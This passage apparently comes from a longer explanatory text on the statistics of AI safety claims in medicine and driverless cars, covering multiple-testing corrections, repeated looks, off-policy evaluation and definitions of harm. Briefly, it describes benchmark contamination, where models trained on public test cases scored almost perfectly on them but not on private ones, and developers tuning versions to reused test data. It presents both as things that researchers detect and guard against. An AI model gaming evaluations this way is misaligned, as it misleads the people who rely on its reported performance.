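Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the error rate. The hospital chooses an order before seeing the data, tests each threshold at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. If it had chosen the order 5, 10, 15, 20, all four thresholds in the table would pass. A false positive can occur only if the first threshold with no real difference passes, which has a 5% chance. The risk is choosing a bad order. If the hospital had started with a threshold of 30 and found a p-value of 0.20, it would have had to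 stop without claiming a difference at any threshold.

Bonferroni and Holm ignore the similarity between neighbouring thresholds and are therefore stricter than necessary. Resampling the maximum statistic takes account of it:

1. At each threshold, divide the tool's advantage by its standard error to get a z value.
2. Draw a paired bootstrap sample of the 1,000 cases and recalculate the advantage at every threshold.
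3. Subtract the original advantage at each threshold, so that only chance variation remains. Convert the results to z values and record the largest.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and find the value that the largest z exceeds in only 2.5% of the repeats.

That value replaces the usual 1.96 and will be close to it if the thresholds give almost the same decisions. If the decisions are unrelated, it will be close to 3.02, the Bonferroni value for 20 tests. Westphal and Zapf recommend this method because it controlled false positives in all but their smallest simulated studies. With 100 patients, Bonferroni's familywise error rate reached 10% in the worst case, because the normal approximation behind its p-values is poor in small samples.

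They also applied the method to 569 breast tissue samples, testing three features of the cells at five thresholds each. They required a sensitivity above 90% and a specificity above 70%. Only one of the 15 combinations passed, with a sensitivity of 96.0% and a corrected lower limit of 92.1%.

The same resampling can produce a simultaneous confidence band, which is a set of intervals wide enough that all of them contain their true values in 95% of studies. If the two-sided critical value were 2.5, the interval at the running example's threshold would widen from about −3.1 to +0.1 points to about −3.5 to +0.5. A reader could then pick any threshold after seeing the band and still trust its interval.

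### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses these corrections to find thresholds that keep a system's harm rate below a chosen limit. For each threshold, researchers calculate a p-value for the null hypothesis that the harm rate is above the limit. They then apply a method that controls the familywise error rate and keep the thresholds that pass. They can use the same data to choose among these, for example by picking the one with the fewest false alarms, because the method bounds the chance that any threshold that passed has a harm rate above the limit.

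*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a simple p-value for this purpose. If the observed harm rate R is below the limit L in a sample of m cases, then

p = e<sup>−2m(L − R)²</sup>

For a 6% limit and the running example's harm rate of 4.5% in 1,000 cases, the formula gives a p-value of 0.64. The formula also works for graded harm scores between 0 and 1, and it is very cautious. For yes-or-no harm, an exact binomial calculation gives about 0.02. Neither p-value shows that the tool is safer than the clinicians, because the clinicians' 6% rate is an estimate. The paired comparison, which accounts for that uncertainty, gave a two-sided p-value of 0.064.

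The guarantee also assumes that future patients resemble those in the sample. If they don't, a threshold that passed may no longer keep harm below the limit.

### Why requiring every success needs no correction

A hospital might claim that its tool is no worse than clinicians on both missed emergencies and false alarms. To support this claim, the tool must pass a separate test for each type of error. If the claim is false, the tool is unacceptably worse on at least one type, and it has only a 2.5% chance of passing that test by mistake. Requiring it to pass the other test as well can only reduce the chance of a false claim.

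Requiring an AI system to pass two tests increases the risk of missing a true safety advantage. If the system has an 80% chance of passing each test and the two are independent, its chance of passing both is 64%.

A claim that the tool is also better on at least one of the two types of error needs a correction for multiple comparisons, because either result could support it. Holm's method requires the smaller of the two superiority p-values to be below half the usual significance threshold.

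### Many models, prompts, outcomes and subgroups

Researchers can search across models, tools and prompts as well as thresholds. Wu and colleagues tested 45 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical references before answering, and used three kinds of prompt. Comparing every pair of the 24 systems in their main analysis would take 276 tests. If all the systems were equally good, about 14 of those tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

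They corrected the p-values within each figure, using Holm's method for some and the Benjamini–Hochberg method for others. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false positives among the significant findings, which is a looser standard than limiting the chance of even one, as Holm's method does. Correcting within figures also leaves some risk of false positives across the whole paper. Five independent figures, each with a 5% familywise error rate, would together have a 23% chance of at least one false positive.

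In both of the randomised study's planned comparisons, physicians with access to AI scored higher than those without it, and both differences remained significant after Holm's correction. Physicians who actually used AI had an even larger advantage (p < 0.001). Correcting for multiple tests would hardly affect that p-value, but the physicians chose whether to use AI, so Wu and colleagues do not treat the difference as causal.

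The finding that the clinical tools outperformed the top general models also looks robust to selection. Wu and colleagues picked the four general models for their high scores on the same cases, which would tend to bias the comparison in those models' favor.

The four clinical tools did not differ significantly from one another in severe errors after Holm's correction. With six pairs to compare, the smallest p-value had to be below 0.0083 for any difference to be significant. That threshold is hard to meet with only 100 underlying cases, so the result doesn't show that the tools are equally safe.

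Testing many subgroups also raises the chance of a false positive. Kelly and colleagues did not correct their many subgroup results for multiple comparisons, but the size of an effect can still help separate strong findings from weak ones. Among 16,104 women attending their first screening, the AI system recalled 7.1% and the first reader recalled 11.8%, a difference large enough to survive any reasonable correction. The system also found 0.81 more cancers per 1,000 of these women, but this difference was not significant even without a correction (confidence interval −0.03 to 1.64).

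Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real harms harder to detect. The Google system's sensitivity was 4.8 points lower than the first reader's for women of mixed ethnicity, with an interval from 16 points lower to no difference. This is weak evidence because the group had only 21 cancers, but a wider interval after correction would not be a reason to stop checking. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a proper test would need 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each subgroup. Researchers could reasonably apply the correction to claims that a system is safer in a subgroup, but not to warnings of harm, which they would treat as prompts for further study.

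### Waymo's results by crash type and city

Waymo gives each of its comparisons a separate 95% interval and describes no correction for multiple comparisons. It breaks down airbag and injury crashes by crash type in 16 rows and marks 14 reductions as significant. The p-values below come from exact Poisson tests that use Waymo's rounded counts and treat the human rate as known.

| Crash type | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | p-value | Passes Bonferroni | Passes Holm |
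|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 rows with the clearest reductions | – | – | Below 0.00001 | Yes | Yes |
| Front-to-rear, with airbag | 34 | 57 | 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| All other types, with airbag | 2 | 9 | 0.01 | No | Yes |
| Secondary crash, with airbag | 19 | 30 | 0.04 | No | No |
| Head-on, with airbag | 9 | 13 | 0.3 | No | No |

All 14 reductions that Waymo marks as significant remain significant under Holm's method, and 13 do under Bonferroni. The 12 clearest include reductions in injury crashes involving pedestrians (7 observed against 93 expected), cyclists (9 against 65) and motorcyclists (8 against 43).

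Waymo also reports 19 comparisons by city, covering four kinds of crash. Seventeen remain significant after either correction. The other two, the 100% reductions in serious-injury crashes in Austin and Atlanta, are not significant even before correction. Waymo had no such crashes in either city, but at the human rate it would have had only about 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta on average. A fleet with that rate would have none about 3% of the time in Austin and 15% in Atlanta.

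Correcting for multiple tests changes little here because most of the differences are large. The quality of the human comparison matters more. For example, Waymo reports 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, but the reduction would be 23% without its adjustment for crashes that people don't report.

### Repeated looks

Testing the same study repeatedly as data arrive also raises the chance of a false positive. If researchers test at the 5% level after each fifth of the data and stop at the first significant result, the chance is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because the repeated tests share data. With ten repeated tests, the chance is about 19%, and with no limit on the number of tests, a false positive is eventually certain.

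Group-sequential designs fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter limit at each. With five looks, Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 0.016 every time. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts with an extremely strict limit and ends close to the usual one:

| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for the p-value | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0084 | 0.023 | 0.041 |

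The second method suits most safety claims because it makes it hard to declare success from a small amount of early data and has little downside if the study runs to its planned end.

Waymo updates its figures regularly with no planned last look, so an always-valid interval is more suitable. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one chosen time. An always-valid one has a 95% chance of containing it at every look, however many there are, and is therefore wider. One standard method, which averages the likelihood over many possible crash rates, gives these results for Waymo's reductions:

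| Crashes with | Ordinary interval | Always-valid interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 79% to 85% | 77% to 87% |
| Serious injury or death | 85% to 99% | 78% to 99.7% |

Repeated looks therefore can't explain either reduction.

### New software versions

Testing every version against the original human comparator stops small losses from accumulating across updates, but the chance of at least one false positive still grows with each update tested. If a developer proposes 20 updates that are all just bad enough to be unacceptable, and tests each on new data at the 2.5% significance level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

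In simulations of medical software, Feng and colleagues found that performance often deteriorated when each update only had to pass a test at the same fixed significance level, against either the original version or the latest one. They propose policies based partly on alpha-investing, in which the developer has a limited allowance of error, uses some of it on each test and regains some when an update passes. In their simulations, these policies controlled the deterioration while still approving most useful updates.

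Reusing the same test cases also lets a developer who learns which versions passed adapt the next one to peculiarities of those cases, even unintentionally. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, limit this by telling the developer only whether each version passed. The second version can still depend on whether the first passed, the third on the results of the first two, and so on. Five rounds therefore involve 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible tests, and ten rounds involve 1,023.

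A Bonferroni correction for ten rounds would require p-values below about 0.00005. Feng and colleagues relax this threshold by passing each approved version's error allowance on to later tests and by accounting for the similarity between versions. In their experiments, this method approved substantially more good updates while still controlling the error rate.

Wu and colleagues protect their benchmark by keeping 70% of its cases private. To check that this would reveal cheating, they gave one model the public cases with their answers and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models in the study showed this pattern.

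Pooling data from different versions of a driverless car's software can hide a less safe release. If a new release doubled Waymo's injury crash rate, it would cause about seven extra injury crashes over 10 million miles, which would be hard to notice in a pooled total of 183. Testing the release separately would detect the change only about 59% of the time. The release would still have about 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the claim that Waymo is safer than people could remain true even though passengers faced twice the previous risk.

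A system's threshold sometimes has to change even when its software doesn't. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system silently alongside radiologists at two screening services in 2023 and 2024, it recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set its thresholds on data from about 2016. Since then, the services had introduced newer machines, and readers at one service had begun recalling fewer women. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The large retrospective test had measured sensitivity and specificity at the old thresholds, and the live study was too small to establish whether the system was still better than the readers at the new ones.

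## What the system would have done and what people actually did

Many studies test an AI system on old medical records and compare its recommendations with what clinicians did at the time. The clinicians' decisions are realized actions, meaning that someone carried them out and the patient then recovered or didn't. When the system recommends something different, its recommendation is a counterfactual action. Nobody carried it out, so there is no outcome to show whether it was safe.

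What clinicians actually do can also differ from what they intended, because a patient refuses surgery, the scanner is busy, or the pharmacy runs out of the best antibiotic. Suppose clinicians and a system both recommend operating on 100 patients, and ten refuse. The record shows 90 operations, while the system's list still has 100. If the ten who refused die, an analyst could credit the system with avoiding ten deaths, although those patients would presumably have refused surgery if the system had recommended it too.

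The record may also contain the clinicians' reasoning, which gives the system help it wouldn't have if it worked alone. Statisticians call this leakage. For example, a doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lung orders a particular scan, and the order enters the record before anyone makes the diagnosis. A system trained on such records can learn that patients with this order often have clots. It will seem to detect clots when it is partly detecting the doctor's suspicion. Timing errors have a similar effect. If the record lists a blood test result at the time a nurse drew the blood, the system may get the result hours before the clinicians did. Researchers can measure the effect of leakage by deleting such entries and repeating the evaluation.

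### What 1,000 old records can show

In this invented example, a hospital runs a system on the records of 1,000 past patients. The system's decisions match the clinicians' for 800 patients, of whom 24 came to harm. They differ for the other 200, of whom 20 came to harm. In total, 44 patients came to harm under the clinicians' care.

The system's developer announces that it would have prevented 20 harms. This assumes that all 200 of the system's untried choices would have been harmless. If q is the share of those 200 patients who would have come to harm under the system's choices, then

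harms with the system = 24 + 200q

| Assumption about the 200 patients | q | Total harms | Compared with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system harms none of them | 0% | 24 | 20 fewer |
| Same rate as among the other 800 | 3% | 30 | 14 fewer |
| Same rate as under the clinicians | 10% | 44 | No difference |
| Half as high again as under the clinicians | 15% | 54 | 10 more |
| The system harms all of them | 100% | 224 | 180 more |

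The recorded outcomes aren't enough to determine q, so any total from 24 to 224 is consistent with the data. Ruling out even an implausible total like 224 requires outside knowledge, such as earlier trials of the treatments that the system recommends.

Even with a million patients in the same proportions, the system's harm rate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 22.4%, because the uncertainty comes from missing outcomes rather than a small sample. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty. The range is as wide as the share of patients on whom the system and the practitioners disagree, here 20 percentage points. If they disagreed on only ten patients in 1,000, the range would be one percentage point wide, but the system could prevent at most ten harms.

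The 3% assumption is probably generous. The clinicians' own harm rate was 10% when the system disagreed with them and 3% when it agreed, which suggests that the disagreements involved harder cases. For the same reason, the gap is not evidence that clinicians should follow the system.

In the paired comparisons described earlier, a judge could rate the harm of both the system's and the practitioner's decisions on every case, because neither decision had to be carried out. With actual outcomes, researchers can observe only the result of the decision that was carried out. They therefore can't identify the discordant pairs that McNemar's test counts, so they can't use the test.

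### Selective labels

Sometimes the clinician's action determines whether anyone learns the right answer. Suppose doctors biopsy 100 of 1,000 patients and find 30 cancers. A system would also have chosen 100 patients. The doctors biopsied 70 of those patients and found 25 of the cancers among them, but nobody biopsied the other 30.

If an analyst assumes that those 30 patients had no cancer, the system finds 25 cancers and the doctors find 30, so the system looks worse. If the analyst leaves them out, 36% of the system's biopsies find cancer, compared with 30% of the doctors', so the system looks better. The true number of cancers among the patients the system chose could be anything from 25 to 55. This is called the selective labels problem because the "labels", or correct answers, exist only for cases that people selected.

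Long follow-up can supply many of the missing labels. Kelly and colleagues counted breast cancers that doctors found up to 39 months after a scan, so their AI system could be credited with detecting a cancer that the first reader had missed. Follow-up doesn't help when the action changes the outcome. If a doctor admits and treats a man with chest pain and he recovers, follow-up can't show whether he would have survived at home.

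### Confounding

It is difficult to estimate q from similar patients whose clinicians did what the system recommends, because the clinicians' reasons for choosing a treatment often affect the outcome too.

Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 50% to 40% in severely ill patients and from 10% to 5% in mildly ill ones. Doctors mostly give it to the sickest, so 80% of treated patients are severely ill, compared with 20% of untreated patients. Overall, 33% of treated patients die, compared with 18% of untreated ones. The drug seems to nearly double the risk of death even though it helps both groups, and a system that learned from the totals would withhold it. Severity is a confounder, a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome.

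Comparing severe cases only with severe cases, and mild with mild, solves the problem in this example because the record includes severity. Random assignment would solve it even for factors that nobody recorded. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that, without random assignment, no statistical test can establish that the data include every confounder. Establishing this requires knowledge of the disease and of how doctors treat it.

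In intensive care, the data probably don't include every factor that influences treatment. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that a clinician's overall impression of a patient affects treatment but may never enter the record. Families also influence treatment. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* notes that doctors rarely withhold treatment from critically ill patients unless the family has decided to stop it. The few untreated patients in the records may therefore have been dying anyway, so their deaths are weak evidence of what withholding treatment would do to others.

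### Off-policy evaluation

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well a new one would work. Its best-known method, importance weighting, gives extra weight to patients who received the treatment the new policy would have chosen.

Suppose doctors give drug A to 25 of 100 patients with some condition, and a system would give it to all 100. Each patient who received A stands in for four patients and gets a weight of 1 / 0.25 = 4, while the others get a weight of zero. If 5 of the 25 were harmed, the estimated harm rate for the system is 4 × 5 / 100 = 20%.

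When treatment involves a series of decisions, the weights multiply:

estimated value = (1/N) × Σ w<sub>n</sub>R<sub>n</sub>

w<sub>n</sub> = Π<sub>t</sub> [π<sub>e</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) / π<sub>b</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)]

Here N is the number of patients and R<sub>n</sub> is a score for patient n's outcome. At each step t, s<sub>t</sub> is the patient's recorded condition and a<sub>t</sub> is the treatment the patient received. The fraction divides the probability that the new policy would choose that treatment by the probability that clinicians would.

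The estimate is right on average if the recorded condition includes every confounder and there is overlap, meaning that clinicians sometimes did whatever the new policy would do. If they never did, there are no patients to reweight. If they did so for one patient in 100, that patient has a weight of 100, and a single death can change the result completely.

Overlap shrinks quickly as decisions accumulate. If a system recommends a single treatment at each step and clinicians choose the same one 60% of the time, the chance that they match at all 13 steps is 0.6<sup>13</sup>, or about one in 770, and patients whose treatment differs at any step get a weight of zero.

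Gottesman and colleagues demonstrated this effect using records of 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis, an infection that damages the organs. Every four hours, a policy had to choose doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 had any weight in the evaluation of the learned policy. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for patients in general. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had any weight.

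The estimates were correspondingly poor. Scores ran from −100 if everyone died to +100 if everyone survived, but the basic estimators gave values far outside that range. One steadier method ranked a policy of never treating anybody above all the others, because the only patients whose care matched it were those who had needed neither treatment. Another method, which filled the gaps with a model of how patients respond, ranked the learned policy above the doctors. But the model was too optimistic. Used alone, it gave the learned policy about 70 points, even though a policy under which nobody died would score only 50 after a discount for the length of a typical stay.

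The learned policies were also unstable. When the researchers sorted patients' conditions into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. Gottesman and colleagues advise evaluating only policies that stay close to what doctors already do, and checking how many patients the estimate depends on.

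### The AI Clinician

Five months after that warning, three of its co-authors helped publish a much more confident result. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) reported that the treatments its system chose had a reliably higher value, on average, than those chosen by human clinicians.

The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 admissions at one teaching hospital. It sorted each patient's condition into one of 750 states every four hours and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The researchers built 500 versions, picked the one with the best lower confidence limit, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other hospitals. On the scale from −100 to +100, it scored 84.5 and the clinicians scored 56.9. Testing on other hospitals' records guards against picking a version that scored well by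 chance, but those records also lack outcomes for treatments that nobody gave.

The size of the estimated effect is a reason to suspect the method. If the scores were right, the system would have prevented about two-thirds of deaths or more just by changing the doses of two standard treatments.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found that in the original paper's results, a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 versions. They attributed this warning sign partly to the patients, about two-thirds of whom had never received vasopressors, and partly to the weighting. When a patient died despite standard care, the death lowered the clinicians' score, but it had almost no weight in the AI Clinician's score if the system would have treated that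 patient differently. Recommending different treatment for the hardest cases could therefore keep those deaths from lowering the system's score.

Another problem was that within one four-hour period, a patient's blood pressure could collapse, a doctor could give a vasopressor, and the pressure could recover. The summary may then show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, and a system could learn from this to give the drug to people who don't need it. This resembles leakage, because the patient's recorded condition already reflects the treatment. Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledged that the system had some laboratory results before clinicians would have had them.

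When Jeter and colleagues recreated the method, their version recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. This shows the method can give bad advice, but not that the original system did. Their version used one-hour periods and a much sicker group of 5,366 patients, 40% of whom died.

The original paper's second argument was that death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues had already plotted death rates in the same way for their own learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment. All three graphs appeared to show that patients did best when their doctors' doses matched the policy's. The main reason is that sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to match the treatment of patients who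 survive.

Researchers still use this kind of evidence. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used 47,144 intensive care stays to train one policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths. Mortality was higher where clinicians' doses were closer to the pain-only policy (correlation 0.12) and lower where they were closer to the policy trained on both goals (correlation −0.32). Romero-Hernández and Camara suggest that including survival in the goal could be critical for learning safer policies.

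Patients' other illnesses could also explain both correlations. In the same study, the pain-only policy agreed more with clinicians when patients had many other illnesses, and the policy that included survival agreed less. Patients with many illnesses are more likely to die, so both correlations could appear even if the doses made no difference to survival. Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge that the results are associations and that confounding could affect them.

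The AI Clinician's developers planned a more realistic test. MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, a copy of a trial registry entry, describes the test. The system would run in "shadow mode" in two British hospital trusts, making recommendations from live data without showing them to the doctors on duty. Because the data are live, the system can't use results that don't exist yet. But the doctors still decide every treatment, so when the system disagrees with them, no one can observe the outcome of its choice. The developers planned to show clinicians the recommendations in a later stage.

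An average can also obscure the types of cases in which a system performs poorly. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated another system's recommendations for 6,928 sepsis patients. They judged the recommendations better overall than the original clinicians' decisions but significantly worse in complex cases, where a hospital might most want help.

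### The range of possible answers in ICU-Sepsis

Researchers can calculate how much their results depend on what they assume untried treatments would have done. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, did this in November for ICU-Sepsis, a simulated intensive care unit that other researchers built from the same hospital database as the AI Clinician.

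The simulation has 713 patient states and 25 possible treatments in each, or 17,825 combinations. Doctors used only 2,238 of these more than 20 times, the minimum for estimating what happens next. For the other 87%, the simulation uses an assumption instead of an estimate. The default assumption is that a rare treatment works like the average of the common treatments for patients in that state. An alternative is that every rare treatment kills the patient.

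If treatments were chosen at random, an estimated 78% of patients would survive under the default assumption and 1% under the other. Random treatment looks about as good as the clinicians' treatment under the default because each rare and possibly dangerous choice is counted as an average of the choices doctors commonly make.

The table adds the most optimistic possibility, in which every rare treatment saves the patient.

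| Policy | Rare treatments always kill | Rare treatments are average | Rare treatments always save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common treatments | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Clinicians | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random treatment | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

These ranges correspond to the 24 to 224 harms in the invented example. The clinicians' range is wide because 48% of their simulated patients receive at least one rare treatment. A policy that never uses rare treatments has a single value instead of a range.

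Alif and colleagues call a comparison "certified" if one policy's lowest possible value is above the other's highest. No policy is certified to beat the clinicians, because the best one, at 0.875, is below the clinicians' upper limit of 0.892. Across a larger set of learned policies, only 6.6% of comparisons involving rare treatments are certified.

Many more comparisons pass if we assume that rare treatments have no hidden benefit, meaning they are no better than the average of the common ones. The clinicians' upper limit then falls to 0.782, and 11 of the 18 other policies that Alif and colleagues compared with the clinicians are certified as better. In the larger set, the share of certified comparisons rises to 46.3%. The assumption is plausible if doctors avoid certain treatments because they are dangerous, but the benchmark's data can't confirm it. Half of the claims that depend on it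 fail if rare treatments have even 9% of the largest possible hidden benefit.

The clinicians' range is wider than it needs to be because the benchmark discards the outcomes of their rare treatments, which have too few cases to estimate each treatment's effect reliably. Clinicians actually gave those treatments, and the hospital recorded which patients survived, whereas the outcomes missing for the other policies never existed. In Gottesman and colleagues' group of patients from the same database, 79% survived, which is close to the default value of 0.782. No policy is certified as better than the clinicians partly because the benchmark leaves out these recorded outcomes.

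But the value of 0.875 for the best policy is also uncertain, because the method treats the estimates for common treatments as exact. Alif and colleagues checked their method on a sepsis simulator in which they knew the right answers. None of 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong when the estimates were exact, but about one in ten was wrong when the estimates came from simulated hospital records. When they also hid which patients had diabetes, the share of wrong answers reached 43.7%, compared with 7.5% when they didn't. A real hospital's records may omit several such confounders, and these ranges don't account for them.

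### Simulated crashes

Developers of driverless cars can test whether their software would have avoided a crash that a person had. They reconstruct the crash in a simulation and rerun it with the software driving instead of the person. Waymo used this method in its 2022 comparison with the NIEON driver model, in which its software prevented 75% of the collisions.

A test like this includes only situations in which a person crashed, so it can't reveal crashes that the software would have caused where people drove safely. Suppose people have 100 crashes in 50 million miles, and the software avoids 75 of them in simulation. If it also causes one new crash every 500,000 miles in situations that people handle well, it will have 125 crashes over the same distance, 25 old and 100 new, which is more than people had. The claim that it "would have prevented 75% of crashes" has the same flaw as the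 claim about 20 harms in the hospital example. To find the new crashes, developers also have to simulate ordinary driving.

A simulation of what the software would have done also has to predict how other people would have reacted. If the software brakes a second earlier than the human driver did, the recording no longer shows what the car behind would have done. Replaying that car's original path may produce a rear-end crash that any real driver would have avoided, while assuming its driver always reacts perfectly may miss a real danger. The same uncertainty arises when a safety driver takes over from the software during testing and the developer simulates whether a crash would have followed.

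The best way to validate a simulation is to compare its predictions with what actually happens. Developers can simulate trips that the software has already driven and check that the simulated car brakes and steers the same way. They can also stage emergencies on a test track and compare the results. Neither test shows how real road users would respond to the software in traffic. A stronger test is to predict the crash rate of a new release before it goes on the road and then compare the prediction with the release's actual record, though for serious crashes this can take many millions of miles.

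A driverless car's real crashes and near misses are especially useful for validating a simulation, because a simulation that predicts ordinary trips well may still fail in an emergency, when tyres slip and people panic. If it can't reproduce the real crashes and near misses, there is little reason to trust its predictions about crashes that never happened.

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes on real roads makes it less likely that its simulations were far too optimistic, but it doesn't confirm the 75% figure. The simulated cases were fatal crashes in which another road user had created the danger, while the road record covers injury crashes of every kind and comes from cars running much newer software. For judging the service so far, the road record is better evidence because the cars actually drove those miles. Simulation is most useful for software that hasn't driven enough to have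 a record.

### Harm to individuals and harm on average

A system can harm fewer patients overall than clinicians do and still harm some who would have been safe with clinicians. Suppose a perfect trial shows that clinicians harm 4.4% of patients and the system harms 3.0%. The patients harmed by the system may all be people whom the clinicians would also have harmed, or they may all be people who would have been safe with the clinicians. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities, because each patient receives only one kind of care.

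*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) compares two definitions of harm that treat this problem differently. Under the counterfactual definition, a treatment harms a patient if that patient does worse with it than they would have done with standard care. Under the interventionist definition, a treatment is harmful if the average outcome is worse with it. In the example, the system is not harmful in the interventionist sense, but it may cause counterfactual harm to between 0% and 3.0% of patients.

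The case for the counterfactual definition is that an average improvement can hide harm to many people. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) describes a treatment that helps 60% of people and hurts the other 40% by the same amount. It improves the average outcome, but a doctor who promised to do no harm might refuse to give it to everyone.

If harm is either present or absent, and causing a harm is exactly as bad as failing to prevent one, the two definitions lead to the same choice. They can lead to different choices if causing harm is worse. Suppose each harm the system causes is twice as bad as a harm it prevents. Since the system's total is 1.4 percentage points lower, the switch is acceptable only if it newly harms no more than 1.4% of patients. The trial's results are consistent with any figure up to 3.0%, so they don't show whether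 the switch is acceptable.

Sawant and Stensrud argue that the counterfactual definition has a further problem when there are several treatments and more than two possible outcomes. Their hypothetical example about tuberculosis has six outcomes, from worst to best: death, extensively resistant infection, less resistant infection, latent infection, cure with side effects, and cure without side effects.

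| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 have latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 have extensively resistant infection, 1/2 are cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 have less resistant infection, 1/6 are cured without side effects |

Between half and two-thirds of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none. Between half and two-thirds do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet between two-thirds and five-sixths do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A hospital that always switched to whichever treatment helped more people than it harmed could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, to weak ones, and back to no treatment.

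This happens because the rule counts how many people do better but not how much better, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. The interventionist definition avoids the circle by giving each outcome a value and comparing averages. But someone has to choose the values, which is the same kind of judgement as choosing severity weights. Sawant and Stensrud show that different reasonable-looking choices can rank either strong antibiotics or no treatment first.

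Sawant and Stensrud constructed their case to produce the circle, which can't arise for a simple harm rate like those in the running example. Their objection that no one can observe counterfactual harm applies more widely. A good trial can measure averages, so comparing them is more practical for most claims that a system is safer than people. A separate limit on individual harm may still make sense where people see causing an injury as much worse than failing to prevent one.

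In September 2026, Jin and Egami published a method for setting such a limit. It lets users cap the chance that a new person receives a treatment that makes them worse off. With a cap of 1%, the expected number of such people is at most ten in 1,000. For each person, the method tests the hypothesis that treatment would harm them, and it recommends treatment only if the p-value is low enough.

No one can check that hypothesis directly, even for past patients, but observed outcomes still limit how common harm can be, because a treated person who did well can't have been harmed by the treatment. The method calibrates its p-values using observable stand-ins for harm, such as a bad outcome after treatment. In a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds without assuming that any model of the outcomes is correct. With ordinary records, it holds only approximately and requires, among other things,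 that the data include every confounder.

The guarantee limits harm but doesn't show that the treatment is worthwhile. As Jin and Egami point out, treating a random 1% of people would also satisfy a 1% limit. They developed the method for comparing treatment with no treatment when outcomes are either good or bad. A hospital could in principle define "treatment" as following an AI system and "no treatment" as leaving the decision to clinicians. But the full guarantee would require data from an experiment that randomly assigned patients to one or the other.

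Once a hospital adopts a system, it can see how patients do under the system but no longer knows how they would have done with its clinicians. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) use earlier data on standard care to estimate an upper limit on how well each person would have done with that care. They then require the new treatment to come within a set distance of that limit. So far they have tested the method mainly on simulated chemical reactions and film ratings, not on patients. It also depends on the earlier data remaining relevant, or on correcting for how patients have changed.

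## Trials in which the system affects real decisions

Old records don't include the outcomes that a system's decisions would have produced where they differed from the clinicians' decisions. A randomised trial can provide evidence about those outcomes. Researchers randomly assign patients, clinicians or whole clinics to care with or without the system, then compare patients' outcomes.

Random assignment removes confounding, because chance alone decides who gets the system. The confidence interval allows for any imbalance that chance leaves behind.

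Letting a system affect real decisions doesn't make rare harms easier to measure. If clinicians seriously harm one patient in 1,000 and a system halves that rate, a trial needs about 47,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. Most trials are much smaller, so researchers usually measure a more common surrogate outcome, such as errors that experts find in patients' notes.

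Clinicians without the tool may also learn from colleagues who use it. Suppose the tool cuts its users' error rate from 10% to 6%, and this learning cuts their colleagues' rate from 10% to 8%. The trial will show a benefit of 2 percentage points instead of 4. Assigning whole clinics to one group or the other reduces this problem, but it makes the trial less precise because results within a clinic tend to be similar.

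If developers change the software during a trial, the result is an average over several versions, and patients may never encounter some of them again.

### Three comparisons

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| System alone against humans alone | Would harm fall if the system replaced people? |
| Humans with the system against humans without it | Would harm fall if people had the system's help? |
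| System alone against humans with the system | Do people make the system safer by supervising it? |

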